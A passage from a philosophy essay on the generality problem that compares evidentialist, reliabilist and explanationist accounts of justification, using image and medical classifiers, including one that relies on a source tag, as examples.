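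Neither figure comes from a more specific class than the other. "Patients at hospital A" leaves out age, and "patients over 80 elsewhere" leaves out the hospital. An evidentialist can reasonably say that the doctor should be less than 95% confident, or should suspend judgment until someone checks the local records. But the evidentialist can't say how much less confident the doctor should be without deciding how closely this patient resembles each group.

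Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, on a book by the evidentialist Kevin McCain, lists the fit between beliefs and evidence among the central challenges for evidentialists. Kearl (2023) raises another difficulty in *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence*, which is that two people with the same evidence can apparently be justified in drawing different conclusions because they have different skills. For instance, if a statistician and a novice read the same test report, only the statistician might be able to work out how often positive outputs are correct. If justification depends on such skills, we have to decide how broadly to describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories based on intellectual skills inherit the generality problem if those skills are reliable processes.

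Some philosophers combine the two approaches. Goldman has suggested that a belief is justified only if the person's total evidence supports it and a reliable process produced it. A doctor at hospital A who knows nothing about the program fails the first condition. A doctor who has seen 950 correct outputs but doesn't know that the manager changed the scanner policy yesterday fails the second, if we count only patients under the new policy. These verdicts are attractive, but the theory needs a reference class for the process and, when the evidence is a track record, for the evidence too.

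### Does the truth of the output explain it?

Explanationists give a more definite account of support. On a simple version of their view, evidence supports a belief if the belief's truth is part of the best explanation of the evidence. For a classifier, the evidence includes its output and, if the user knows it, its record of success.

This seems to identify what is wrong with the horse classifier that followed a source tag. When a network responds to a horse's outline, the horse in front of the camera explains the outline, which explains the output. With the tag classifier, the picture's source explains the output, which would still have been "horse" if the same source had supplied a tagged picture of a cow. The classifier was usually right on that collection because the source supplied mostly horse pictures, but the horse in a particular picture doesn't explain the output.

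The same question gives different answers for the two hospitals with a stable shortcut.

| Classifier | What leads to the output | Does the reported fact help explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Horse classifier that follows the outline | Horse, then outline | Yes |
| Horse classifier that follows the tag | Picture's source, then tag | No |
| Marker classifier at hospital A | Disease, visible illness, staff's choice of scanner, then marker | Yes |
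| Marker classifier at the two-town hospital | Patient's town, building, then marker | No |

Explanationists can therefore distinguish the two marker classifiers even though both are right 95% of the time. But they can't use this test to explain why someone would trust the lung program and not the marker classifier at hospital A, because the disease helps to explain both outputs. They could require a more direct explanation that doesn't pass through the staff's opinion. But the lung program also depends on intermediate steps, from diseased tissue to a shadow on the image to a pattern of pixels, so they would need to say which steps are acceptable.

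It also matters whose explanation counts. A user who has never heard of the source tag may know only that the classifier was right about nearly all the test pictures. The best explanation available to her is probably that it recognises horses. If that explanation counts, her belief is as well supported as one based on the outline. If the true explanation counts, the two beliefs differ in support, but for reasons she can't know about. An explanationist who chooses the true explanation gives up an advantage that many people see in evidentialism, that justification depends on the evidence the believer has.

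### Which explanation is best?

Conee and Feldman object to choosing a process type by the best explanation because different explanations suit different purposes. Their objection also threatens explanationists. For example, whether horses belong in the best explanation of the tag classifier's behavior depends on the question we ask. The best explanation of why it output "horse" for a particular picture mentions the tag but no horse, while the best explanation of why it did well on the whole collection mentions both the tags and the horses.

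An explanationist can reply that the best explanation has to cover all the user's evidence, including the output and the record. But the record can be described in more than one way. If we describe it as "the program is right about 95% of patients", the explanation has to apply to patients generally. If we describe it as "the program is right about 95% of hospital A's patients", something peculiar to hospital A could explain it. Choosing between these descriptions is much like choosing a range of evaluation.

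The difficulty is less severe for explanationists than for reliabilists, because explanationists need to know whether the belief's truth is part of the explanation, not exactly how often similar beliefs are true. For a network that follows the horse's outline, the horse helps explain both the single output and the overall record, so it doesn't matter which one we ask about, but the choice does matter for the tag classifier.

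Conee and Feldman also objected that psychological explanations may not track justification at all. Ralph Baergen had suggested that reliabilists use a theory of vision on which the brain first sorts objects roughly and then more finely. Judging that something is an animal would then be a different process from judging that it is a mountain goat, and probably a more reliable one. But a person can recognise a whale at a glance and have less reason to believe that it is a mammal. So even an excellent psychological explanation can be wrong about which beliefs are better justified. Explanationists avoid this objection because they ask whether the truth of a belief helps explain the evidence, not which psychological category produced the belief.

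### What a shared problem leaves unsolved

Bishop concludes that either the generality problem has a solution or no plausible theory of justification survives. Even if he is right, showing that rival theories share the problem doesn't solve it. In Conee and Feldman's comparison with horse racing, a tipster who says that "the suitable type" of horse wins doesn't become more informative if the other tipsters are equally vague.

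The problem also burdens reliabilists somewhat more than evidentialists. Reliabilists define justification by a success rate, so they need a relevant type and a range for every belief, including Smith's belief about the maple. Evidentialists can often say that what Smith sees supports her belief without mentioning how often such beliefs are true. Bishop accepts that the problem arises for evidentialists only when someone relies on a method because of its track record.

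Beliefs based on classifiers usually depend on the classifier's record. A doctor who sees only the word "diseased" has little evidence besides that record, so an evidentialist has to ask which other patients' results bear on this patient's case. Since evidentialists also need a reference class here, that need is a weak reason to prefer their theory for these beliefs, even if it is a stronger one for beliefs about trees. Reliabilists still have to say whether the rate that matters is the one at hospital A, across all hospitals or among similar patients.
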